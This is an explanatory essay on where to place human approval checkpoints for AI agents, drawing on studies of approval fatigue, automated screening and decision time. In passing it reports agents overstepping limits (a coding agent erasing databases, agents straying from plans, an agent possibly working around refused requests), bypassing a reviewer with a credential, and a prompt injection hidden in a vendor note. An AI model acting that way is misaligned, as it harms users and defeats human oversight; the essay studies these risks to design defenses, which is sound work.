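# Where to place human review in the work of AI agents

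## What does it mean to save human review for the decisions that matter most?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a command line or a database. A person decides what to do with a chatbot's text, but an agent's output goes into a tool, so it can change a file, place an order or send a message without a person acting on it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a critical review of the field, describes an agent as a model inside a control loop, with an interface, a representation of the state of the work and a set of permissions. The permissions deserve as much attention as the model, because a weak model with an administrator's password can delete files that a strong model without credentials can't.

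A pipeline is the whole sequence of steps that one or more agents and people take from instruction to result. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, draw it as a graph with four kinds of node: agents, tools, data sources and human checkpoints. At a checkpoint, work stops until a person decides whether it may continue. Checkpoints take time, and the people responsible for agents don't have enough to review every step, so somebody has to choose where the checkpoints go.

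Take a company that moves its customer records to a new system and gives the job to an agent. The job has 100 steps. The agent reads the structure of the old database, works out which old field corresponds to which new one, copies the records in batches, compares the counts, repairs what failed to load and connects the company's other software to the new system. Ninety-eight steps are of this sort, and if one of them goes wrong, somebody can run it again. The remaining two are to delete the old database and to email every customer about the change. These are irreversible actions: steps whose effects nobody can undo, or only at a cost far above that of the step itself. (Real steps often don't sort themselves this neatly.)

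### How much work runs between two human decisions

The usual yardstick is the 50% time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured in a human expert's working time, at which an agent should succeed half the time. In March 2025 the horizon was about an hour. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling about every 3.6 months. An engineer might well need 27 hours, more than three working days, for the migration, so an agent could do all of it, including the deletion and the emails, between one human decision and the next.

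The number measures how hard a task is for a person, and the agent may run for a much shorter time. It is also set at the level where the agent succeeds in half of its attempts, a success rate no company would accept for work on its customer records. Zhu and Cai, writing about METR's earlier results, add that the test tasks are comparatively clean and that human completion time is not how long an agent can safely work unattended.

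The hours are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to include the uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error of that size, the 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12, which is still more than a working day, to about 62.

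The limit to checkable answers is a bigger restriction, because models are weaker where the work calls for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, although the newest models have moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. In the deletion example, a program can check whether the old and new systems hold the same number of records, but it is harder to test whether anybody in the company still needs something that exists only in the old one.

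In everyday use, people have left agents alone for much less time than the horizons might suggest. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that 99.9% of uninterrupted stretches of work by Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, ended within about 42 minutes, at a time when METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours. The gap is only suggestive, because the first figure is running time and the second is human working time. Among Anthropic's own staff, however, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December. According to Digital Watch's summary of the findings, *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, experienced users moved from approving each action to letting the agent run, and they interrupted it more often when something looked odd.

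By autumn 2026, agents were working for longer stretches. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers who run several agent sessions at once, and a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents at OpenAI finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. In more than half of these tasks, then, a person steps in or the work fails. But a person running several sessions has to divide each hour among them.

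### Four kinds of oversight

Much of the writing on how people should oversee agents is conceptual. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) instead interviewed 17 experienced software developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. They asked what the developers did before, during and after an agent's work, and identified four kinds of oversight.

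A priori control comes first and consists of the limits a developer sets before giving out the task. One developer kept a deny list of things the agent must never delete. Others wrote standing instructions into a file the agent reads first, and some left the default settings alone. Co-planning comes next. The developer and agent draft a plan together, split the task into small, separately testable pieces, and sometimes start from a fragment of code the developer has written by hand. Real-time monitoring means watching the logs while the agent works and stopping it if it strays. Post hoc review means examining the finished work or the record of what the agent did.

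The developers talked most about after-the-fact review. They hardly did any live monitoring, and most never actively looked at the agent's reasoning as it worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that the small size of the tasks helps explain this, since the agent finished quickly and a glance at the result was enough. That explanation may not apply to a 27-hour job. The sample is also narrow, since 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The division into before, during and after comes partly from the interview questions.

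Two forms of permission overlap with these four kinds. Plan approval is a person's permission for the intended course of work before it starts, and it is the natural end of co-planning. Action approval is permission for a single step, given just before the agent takes it. It belongs partly to a priori control, because someone must decide beforehand which steps will trigger a request, and partly to live monitoring, because the request arrives during the work. In the migration, a manager gives plan approval by reading the list of 100 steps and agreeing to it. An agent that asks the manager whether it may now delete the old database is requesting action approval.

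Approving a plan takes little effort, and several of the developers relied on it heavily. They assumed the agent had followed the plan, so they read the plan instead of checking the work. But agents do not always follow their plans. One developer said that an agent sometimes followed instructions and sometimes went off on a tangent, and another found that after half an hour or an hour the agent began doing things nobody had asked for.

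After-the-fact review, the kind of oversight developers relied on most, has a different weakness. It comes too late to fix mistakes in the two irreversible steps. If a reviewer finds a badly copied batch the next morning, the agent can copy it again from the old database, but only if that database still exists. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite a real case in which a coding agent from the company Replit erased databases.

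### The proposal and its five assumptions

The natural response is to put a person in front of the steps that nobody can take back. This is standard advice by now. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook treatment, recommends explicit human confirmation before an agent sends emails, deletes files or makes purchases, and condenses the advice into a rule:

$$\text{escalate} \iff p_{\text{success}} < \tau \;\lor\; \text{action} \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{irreversible}} \;\lor\; \text{cost} > B$$

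The agent stops and asks a person if its chance of success falls below a threshold τ, if the action is on a list of irreversible ones, or if the cost exceeds a budget B. Checking the budget takes only simple arithmetic. The other two conditions require a trustworthy estimate of the chance of success and a complete list of irreversible actions, which may not exist.

Human review is commonly advised but rarely built in. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026), a study of workflows for the automation platform n8n, found that only 2.78% of them put a person between the model's output and the resulting action. In 68.32%, the output led to an action directly or through fixed program logic. Many of those actions may be trivial, so these figures don't show that review is missing where it is needed.

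The proposal goes further than the rule by automating the checks on the 98 routine steps, so that people have more time for the two irreversible ones. Say an engineer has 100 minutes to review the migration. If the engineer reviews every step, each gets one minute. If a program checks the 98 routine steps, the engineer can spend 50 minutes on the deletion and 50 on the emails.

The 98 steps still need to be checked, even if the checks are automated. If each step has a 1% chance of a fault, independently of the others, all 98 come out right in only about 37% of migrations (0.99 to the power of 98). Automated screening uses a program, usually another AI model, to allow or block the agent's steps without asking a person. If it stops nine faults in ten and the agent repairs them, the figure rises to about 91%. These numbers are made up, but they show how much the engineer who spends 50 minutes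 on the deletion relies on screening to catch faults in the other steps.

The agent must also be unable to bypass the checkpoint. *Guarded Commits* (2026) describes an agent seeking to merge its code into a protected branch, the official version of a program. A person reviews the assembled evidence first, because a local rollback can't cleanly undo the merge. But if the agent has a credential that works directly on the merge interface, it can bypass the reviewer. In the migration, then, the agent must not hold a password that lets it delete the database before the engineer has agreed. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, treat approval gates as part of the harness, the software around the model that constrains its actions. This is a much stronger safeguard than instructing the model to ask first.

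Even with a checkpoint that holds, the proposal rests on five assumptions:

1. Approving everything fails. If people could examine 100 requests in a row with equal care, the company could let them do it. The proposal presupposes that they can't, and that approval of every step turns into a rubber stamp, a review that approves nearly everything because the reviewer does not, or cannot, evaluate it.
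2. More time improves a decision. Fifty minutes on the deletion must catch faults that one minute would miss.
3. Somebody can identify the important steps in advance. A dangerous step that is not on the list runs among the 98, and no person sees it.
4. The reviewer still understands the work on reaching the important steps. Perhaps the agent matched two fields wrongly at step 12, and customers who had refused marketing mail now appear as customers who want it. At the email step the text is fine and the list of recipients is complete, and only someone who knows about step 12 would hesitate.
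5. The time saved goes to the important steps. An engineer who still spends one minute on each of the two can get through 50 migrations in 100 minutes, and a manager may like that better.

If more time turns out not to improve decisions, the company still gets decisions of the same quality for less work. But if it can't identify the important steps in advance, it may end up worse off than before, because when every step needed approval, someone would at least have seen the request.

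### The rival arrangements

The company could keep a person at every step, with the advantage that nobody would need to know beforehand which steps are dangerous. But besides the fatigue, this has a logical difficulty, which *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) illustrates with an example. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Midway, the agent reads a vendor's note containing hidden instructions, and later it asks for permission to send a file to the auditor. That request looks fine by itself, because the user wanted the auditor to get a file. The violation comes from the steps combined, so even an alert reviewer who judges them one at a time can't see it. The paper recommends organising approval around consequences and keeping a record of where each file came from that does not depend on the agent's own account.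 Reviewing only two steps out of 100, as proposed, has the same difficulty unless the reviewer also sees what led up to them.

The company could instead require no approvals and monitor the agents. Osmani, in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, calls the extreme form of this "management by exception," in which a coordinating program feeds agents from a queue of tasks and people step in only when something fails. This takes very little human time and may be enough for the 98 routine steps. It is a poor fit for the deletion, because a command that deletes a database can finish before anyone has read its entry in the log.

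The remaining option is to change the steps so that fewer of them are irreversible. For agents that release irreversible effects, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends staging, which means preparing an effect where someone can still withdraw it. It also recommends a log of effects and protection against duplicates, so that an agent that repeats a step after a lost connection doesn't email everybody twice. To show that these measures work, it recommends reporting the rates of duplicates and leftover damage when testers deliberately cause time-outs and restore earlier states. In the migration, the company could lock the old database for three months before deleting it. The deletion would then be almost as harmless as the other 98 steps, though the company would need some extra storage and would keep old customer data for longer. The emails are harder to make reversible, because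 the agent can hold them in an outbox for a day or send them to 50 customers first, but nobody can recall them once they have gone out to everyone.

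## Why do people approve agents' actions without checking them?

Anthropic provides the most direct test of the first assumption, that approving everything fails. Claude Code used to ask the user before it ran a command or changed a file. In August 2026, the company made automated screening, called auto mode, the default for most individual and team subscribers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents the evidence for the change.

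### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew that somebody was evaluating them, but not on what. They worked in an environment set up for the study, where permission requests interrupted them from time to time. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. (Nothing dangerous ever ran, because only the words on the screen were different.)

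Testers stopped only 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic also compared the testers' decisions with auto mode's, command by command. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers blocked 6 that auto mode had let through. By subtraction, both blocked 137 and neither blocked 110. Running both checks on every command would therefore have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone, a small gain for the attention of 1,053 people. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that auto mode also caught, but only 6 of the 116 that it missed, or about 5%. Six cases are too few to support a firm conclusion, but they suggest that a tired human may not catch much of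 what a screening program misses.

There are good reasons to discount the result somewhat. Anthropic sells the product and wanted to remove the requests. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and approving a dangerous command in a throwaway environment isn't unreasonable if the aim is to finish the session. An engineer might well read a command more closely if it would wipe a week of unsaved work.

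The commands may also have suited the program, because they were clearly dangerous and agents' real mistakes often aren't. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported that auto mode's screening missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. It conceded that someone who carefully approves every action by hand would arguably lose by switching. Both posts advise people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. A program that blocked everything would have scored 100% in the experiment, but the 89% doesn't come from indiscriminate blocking, since the earlier post puts auto mode's false-alarm rate at 0.4% across 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff.

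I would put less weight on the decline from 17% to 5%.

Each tester saw only one planted command, so the decline in detection compares different people and doesn't follow anyone over time. People who click without reading reach the fiftieth request sooner, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the command's position in the session was random. Approval fatigue, the decline in attention of people who have to give permission repeatedly, can explain why detection fell during a session. It can't easily explain why testers who had only just started caught only 17% of the dangerous commands. Perhaps they were already used to approving requests without reading them at work. The experiment can't show whether this is so, because every tester faced a stream of requests and there was no comparison group that saw them rarely.

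### What people approve in their own work

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests for single actions, according to Anthropic. (The earlier post put it at 93%.) This rate alone is weak evidence of how carefully users check the requests. If one request in 500 is faulty, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8% of requests, so users refuse far more often than safety alone would require. The 97% is concerning only when combined with the experiment, which suggests that users often fail to refuse the requests that matter.

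The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents. This doesn't show that people review well when the question is big enough, because a rejection may express a preference rather than catch an error. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about what makes them step in while an agent works. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%) or chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%). Only 34% named a risky or destructive command. If people reject plans for similar reasons, most rejections are attempts to steer the agent. Plans also differ from single actions in more than the size of the question. They are written in readable sentences and presented before work begins, so it's hard to know which difference makes people look.

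Many users have stopped answering approval requests altogether. By Anthropic's count, 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have at some point switched them off or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had arranged for automatic approval. Reports of damage leave out every case in which a request prevented it, so they can't show how often review works, but they show that the realistic alternative to auto mode is often no check at all.

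Anthropic compared real sessions from May and June 2026 in which users approved actions manually with sessions in which actions were screened automatically. All of the sessions had been flagged by its safety system, and a model graded each for the severity of any harm and for whether the user had explicitly asked for the action. Serious harm from actions the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the automatically screened ones. Users chose their own mode, so people with riskier work may have preferred to approve by hand. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety system flagged screened sessions three times as often as manual ones, serious harm would be more common under screening.

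Developers who review an agent's code carefully aren't necessarily careful about approving its actions. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers it was 67%, a difference small enough to be chance. This matters because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code. However, developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line lists of changes) approved destructive commands less casually.

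Knowing about the risks didn't make developers more careful either. Among those who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they needed to account for because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more requests. Respondents who worked on safety-critical systems also reported more unchecked approvals than other respondents for six of seven types of action. These results are self-reported by volunteers, and people tend to overstate their diligence, so the true rates of unchecked approval may be higher.

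### Faults are rare

At the earlier fault rate of 1 in 500, a developer who answers 100 requests a day meets a fault about once every five working days and sees none on 82% of days (0.998 to the power of 100). If the developer catches 13.6% of faults, as the testers did, they answer about 3,700 requests for every fault they stop, which takes about ten hours at ten seconds per request.

Psychologists have studied this situation for two decades using pictures. In the experiment that started the field, Wolfe and colleagues had people search for a target among distractors and varied how often one appeared. People missed 7% of targets when 50% of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Experience offers little protection against this effect. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*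 reports that when Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe tested expert readers of mammograms, the experts missed 30% of the cancers in ordinary clinical work but only 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common.

A fault rate of 1 in 500, or 0.2%, is lower than in most of these experiments. Mitroff and Biggs studied rates in that range using data from a phone game in which players look for contraband in X-rays of luggage. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

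Why rarity has this effect is fairly well understood. Signal detection theory separates a person's ability to tell targets from non-targets, called sensitivity, from the amount of evidence the person wants before saying that a target is there, called the criterion:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl[z(H) + z(F)\bigr]$$

For a reviewer of agents, H is the share of faulty requests refused, F is the share of harmless requests refused, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A reviewer with a sensitivity d′ of 2 and a neutral criterion (c = 0) refuses 84% of faulty requests and 16% of harmless ones. If the criterion rises to 1 and sensitivity stays the same, the reviewer refuses only 50% of faulty requests and about 2% of harmless ones.

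*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before they reported one (their criterion shifted by 1.80 standard deviations), but their ability to tell targets from non-targets didn't reliably change. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which may be a sign of publication bias, and few studies tested a target prevalence below 1%. But if the general picture is right, teaching reviewers to recognize dangerous commands will help less than one might expect, because reviewers have stopped expecting to see any.

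The shift also makes sense from the reviewer's perspective. If one request in 500 is faulty, the neutral reviewer interrupts the agent needlessly about 80 times, and the strict reviewer about 11 times. Most people would accept a higher risk of missing the fault to avoid those extra interruptions, unless the fault was as serious as deleting a customer database.

Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift when people learned after every picture whether they had been right. Developers probably get similar feedback from approving an agent's requests. When they click yes and nothing bad happens, the next request looks a little safer to them than it is.

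Rarity can't fully explain the misses, though. Searchers in the laboratory typically miss 30 or 40% of rare targets, but Anthropic's testers missed 86%, even though the planted command was clearly dangerous and they only had to read it. Part of the gap may be due to inattention, since people can't spot the danger in a request they haven't read. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the thoughts of 60 people drifted during a search and attributes most of the misses to that.

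### The same request again

Most agents ask for permission in a way that encourages people to approve without checking. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) compared 15 systems that ask for permission during the work and found that most ask about single commands or calls. An agent that runs the same test program 30 times may therefore ask 30 times.

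In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 18 software practitioners described how they deal with permission requests. One worried about permissions at first, but noticed that the agent kept asking for similar things and said that "after that, I stopped caring." Another said that reading every request was exhausting. In a follow-up survey, of the respondents who answered the questions on permission, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, 33.6% said they skim requests, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Yet 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, and 76.6% said they check more carefully when a request is to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Those last two figures are hard to reconcile with a detection rate of 13.6%. Perhaps the respondents are unusually careful, or perhaps they remember the requests they stopped to read and forget the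 others.

A long record of approvals is therefore poor evidence of what somebody wants. Salerno and colleagues warn against tools that learn from past clicks which requests to approve automatically, since the user may have clicked out of habit or because of a deadline. Such a tool would treat approvals the user gave without paying attention as instructions.

Sometimes reading a request wouldn't help, because it shows the command but not its effect on the files. Such requests played a part in 31 of the 290 reports of file damage. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code is in the script.

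A similar problem occurs in hospitals. When a doctor orders a drug by computer, the system may warn about an allergy or a drug interaction, and the doctor can override the warning. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006), a review of the research, found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of such alerts. Many of these overrides are correct. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji et al., 2014) found that prescribers overrode about half of the alerts, and that about half of the overrides were appropriate. Doctors are right to ignore useless warnings, but doing so also builds a habit that leads them to dismiss useful ones.

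The same arithmetic applies when a screening program passes only suspicious actions to a person. Auto mode has a fast filter and a slower check that reconsiders whatever the filter flags. On Anthropic's test data, the filter alone flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the harmful ones. Out of 10,000 actions with 20 faults, it would flag about 19 faults and 848 harmless actions, so that 98% of the alerts would be false. With the slower check added, the program would flag about 17 faults and 40 harmless actions. Nearly one alert in three would then be real, and a reviewer would have some reason to read them. (This assumes that rates from different test sets carry over to one workload, which is optimistic.)

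### A refusal costs more than an approval

The person who approves an agent's action is usually also waiting for the result. A practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster. Another said that under pressure, such as when they have three hours left to deliver, they read nothing, test whether the result works and ship it.

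Approving an action takes one click, and any harm it causes comes later and may fall on somebody else. Refusing stops the work immediately, and the user has to explain what was wrong and may then have to read a different command from the agent. The user also may not know what the refusal achieved. One practitioner refused several requests from OpenAI's agent Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on. The practitioner couldn't tell whether it had found a harmless alternative or a way around the prohibition.

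Organisations can build these incentives into the job. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, a 2023 investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, describes a program at the health insurer that compared each claim with a list of tests and procedures the company considered acceptable for the diagnosis. Company doctors signed the denials for claims that didn't match, often in batches and, according to former employees, without opening the patient's file. According to internal documents, they denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

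The reviews took about 100 hours of doctors' time in total. Ten minutes per case would have taken 50,000 hours, so the doctors could not have reviewed the cases carefully in anything close to the time they spent. They could sign 50 denials at once if they agreed with the program, but to disagree they would have had to open the file and find a reason.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and denied that its doctors reject claims without examining them. It said that the system speeds up payment for routine procedures, and that nobody is refused care because the reviews take place after treatment. These points are relevant to how much harm a wrong denial does, although a patient may still face an unexpected bill. They don't explain how anyone can examine a claim in 1.2 seconds. The doctor's signature added no medical judgment, whether or not the program's rule needed it.

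### Asking less often

If the number of requests were the main problem, people should do better with fewer. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) comes closest to testing this. In its experiment, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 belonged to the task and 7 went beyond it, such as reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

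One group had to decide on all 18 actions and approved 40% of the overreaching ones. For another group, a model let 8 harmless actions through and passed on the other 10, including all 7 that went too far. This group approved 46%. The difference could easily be chance, but there is no hint of an improvement, although the requests were fewer and most of them deserved a no. The people in this group even took longer, about 12 seconds per request against 8. (They had a harder mix of requests, which may account for the extra time.)

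A third group wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were then asked about. That rate can't be fairly compared with the other groups' because it covers only actions that people had chosen to decide case by case. But among the participants whom Yan had assigned at random, the share of overreach this group blocked overall was also 25 percentage points lower than in the group that decided on every action.

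Nearly everyone let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, an overreach that many people would call good service. Excluding that action, the approval rates fall to 32%, 40% and 61%, in the same order. For permanently deleting the timesheet, the listed action most like deleting an old database, they were 35%, 36% and 59%.

Participants had nothing real at stake, and the whole session took about 11 minutes, so fatigue had little time to set in. Fewer requests therefore couldn't reduce fatigue by much, and a cut from 18 requests to 10 is small compared with a cut from 100 to two. But participants still approved more than a third of the actions that nobody had asked for, even though they weren't tired and faults weren't rare.

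## Does more time lead to better decisions?

In the migration example, automated screening raises the engineer's time for the deletion from one minute to 50. This only helps if the engineer can catch something in the extra 49 minutes. Yan's experiment gives some reason to doubt this, since people who spent longer on each request were no better at refusing overreaching actions. But they spent only a few seconds longer, so the experiment is a weak test of whether more time helps.

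Psychologists have mostly studied this question by giving people less time. Szalma, Hancock and Quinn (2008) pooled 827 effect sizes from 125 studies in *A Meta-Analysis Of The Effect Of Time Pressure On Human Performance*. Overall, time pressure slightly harmed performance. In perceptual and cognitive tasks, it made people faster but less accurate. The overall effect probably looks small partly because it combines the gain in speed with the loss in accuracy. The results also varied so much between studies that the average is a poor guide to any single task.

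Even if time pressure made decisions much worse, the engineer couldn't conclude that more time always helps, because someone who already has enough may gain nothing from more.

### How time turns into accuracy

The drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use for choices between two answers, shows when extra time should help. Suppose the engineer has to decide whether the old database is safe to delete. Each moment of looking yields a little evidence, some of it misleading, which moves a running total towards "safe" or "not safe". The engineer decides when the total reaches a threshold a on either side. The strength of the evidence, v, is the average speed at which the total moves towards the right answer. If the total starts halfway between the thresholds and the noise is 1, then

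$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2av}}, \qquad \text{mean time} = \frac{a}{v}\tanh(av)$$

A cautious person sets a high threshold and so takes longer to decide. The table gives accuracy and mean time (in arbitrary units) for several combinations.

| Strength of evidence | a = 1 | a = 2 | a = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| v = 0 | 50% in 1.0 | 50% in 4.0 | 50% in 16.0 |
| v = 0.25 | 62% in 1.0 | 73% in 3.7 | 88% in 12.2 |
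| v = 0.5 | 73% in 0.9 | 88% in 3.0 | 98% in 7.7 |
| v = 1 | 88% in 0.8 | 98% in 1.9 | over 99.9% in 4.0 |

At v = 0.5, more caution clearly pays, but less and less. Going from a threshold of 1 to 2 adds about 7 percentage points of accuracy per unit of time, and going from 2 to 4 adds about 2. (These diminishing returns matter for how to divide time among several decisions.)

When v = 0, more time does not improve the decision. An engineer who sees only the question "Delete the old database?" and a button is in this position. A careful engineer will take longer to answer than a careless one, but both will be right half the time.

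Better evidence can improve a decision more than extra time. Doubling v from 0.5 to 1 gives the same 88% accuracy in a quarter of the time. In the deletion example, the reviewer might learn more from a list of the programs that have read from the old database in the past month than from another half hour with the agent's summary.

The evidence can also favor the wrong decision on average, which makes v negative. At v = −0.5, raising the threshold from 1 to 4 reduces accuracy from 27% to 2%. This could happen if the agent's report leaves out a program that still depends on the old database, because the deletion would then look safer the more carefully the engineer read the report.

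The model fits quick, simple choices best. In a 50-minute review, the engineer also decides what to look at and can find better evidence as they go. Some checks, such as restoring a backup to see whether it works, take longer than a minute. Accuracy may therefore improve in jumps, when there is enough time for a useful test.

### Chess players did worse when they thought for longer

A large study of real decisions seems to contradict all this. Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2022), in *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions*, examined 80,359 moves from 1,592 games between professional chess players. They left out each player's first fifteen moves, which professionals often know by heart, and used the chess program Stockfish to identify the best move in each position. The players chose that move 56.5% of the time and took 2.7 minutes per move on average.

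Each additional minute spent on a move was associated with a 2.3 percentage point drop in the chance of playing the best move. The drop was still 1.6 points after adjusting for the time left on the clock, the complexity of the position and the gap between the best and second-best moves.

The players chose how long to think, moving quickly when the right move was obvious and slowly when it wasn't, so this doesn't mean they would have done better by moving sooner. The table above shows the same pattern. If a player always uses a threshold of 2, easy decisions (v = 1) take 1.9 units and are right 98% of the time, while hard ones (v = 0.25) take 3.7 units and are right 73% of the time. Although the slower decisions are right less often, raising the threshold to 4 would improve both kinds.

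Sunde and colleagues explain their result in much the same way. Their adjustments can't fully remove the problem, because they measure difficulty by the number of positions Stockfish had to search and the gap between its ratings of the two best moves. A position that is hard for Stockfish can be easy for a grandmaster who has seen a similar one.

The time left on the clock is more informative. When Sunde and colleagues held the time spent on the move constant, each extra minute remaining raised the chance of playing the best move by 0.06 points, or about 2 points for half an hour. With time per move again held constant, the chance was about 4 points lower in moves 30 to 39, when players are often short of time because they receive more only at move 40. Sunde and colleagues suggest that players with more time left may feel less stress. These effects are small, and the players partly caused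 their own shortage of time, but the effects are in the expected direction.

Sunde and colleagues also found that thinking for a long time was especially unhelpful in complex positions, but this result is less reliable. Its sign reversed when they measured how bad a move was instead of whether it was the best one.

A company that records how long its reviewers take will probably find, as in chess, that longer reviews end in more mistakes, because reviewers spend more time on difficult cases. A manager could wrongly conclude that a shorter time limit would help. (The same caution applies to the time developers spend before they find a hidden defect.) Measuring the effect of extra time requires assigning review times instead of letting reviewers choose them.

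### Giving more time to the doubtful cases

*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested whether more time helps people who can see an AI's answer. The study focused on anchoring, which means staying too close to the first answer one has seen, here the AI's. Moving away from that answer takes effort, and people tend to stop as soon as they reach something plausible. With more time, they should move further from it.

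In the first experiment, 47 people recruited online predicted whether students would pass or fail a course, using facts such as absences and earlier failures. After some practice, they saw 36 cases with the AI's predictions and had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each. They couldn't move on early. In eight of the cases, the researchers had replaced a correct AI prediction with a wrong one.

People disagreed with these wrong predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25. In the other cases, disagreement stayed at about 10% however much time they had, so the extra time didn't make people more likely to disagree in general. The size of the gain is uncertain, because each of the two percentages is based on 94 answers and the 95% interval for the trend runs from 1.5 to 27 points over the 15 seconds.

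The researchers had also encouraged people to trust the AI too much by telling them it was 85% accurate, when only 58% of the predictions they were shown were correct. People who know an AI's weaknesses from experience may be less anchored to its predictions at first and gain less from extra time.

The second experiment comes close to the proposal for agents. The researchers divided 479 participants into five groups. One group worked without the AI. The other four saw its predictions and had an average of 17.5 seconds per case, but the researchers varied how that time was split across cases. Two of these groups had 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high, and one of the two also saw which level applied.

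| Group | Seconds per case | Correct, all cases | Correct where the AI was wrong and unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| Equal time | 17.5 | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| Time assigned at random | 10 or 25 | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| More time for doubtful cases | 25 or 10 | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, with the reason stated | 25 or 10 | 61.9% | 43.8% |

Shifting time to the cases where the AI was unsure had almost no effect by itself. When the AI was both unsure and wrong, it raised accuracy from 36.4% to 37.5%. Also telling people that they had more time because the AI's confidence was low raised accuracy to 43.8%, which is a real improvement. But no group was told about the low confidence without also getting the extra time, so the "low confidence" label may account for the entire improvement.

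Seeing the AI's answer made a much bigger difference. People who had 25 seconds and no AI got 61.8% of these cases right, 24 points more than people who had the same time but saw a wrong prediction. However, hiding the answer also removes the AI's help when it is right, and the group without AI did no better overall.

So that people could correct the AI, Rastogi and colleagues also withheld three of the ten facts about each student from it and showed them to the participants. When the AI was wrong and confident, people working alone were right only 29.8% of the time, worse than tossing a coin. In the model, v was negative for them, so a few more seconds would probably not have helped. The deletion gets extra time because nobody can undo it, but that time may not help if the agent is wrong and confident that it should delete the database.

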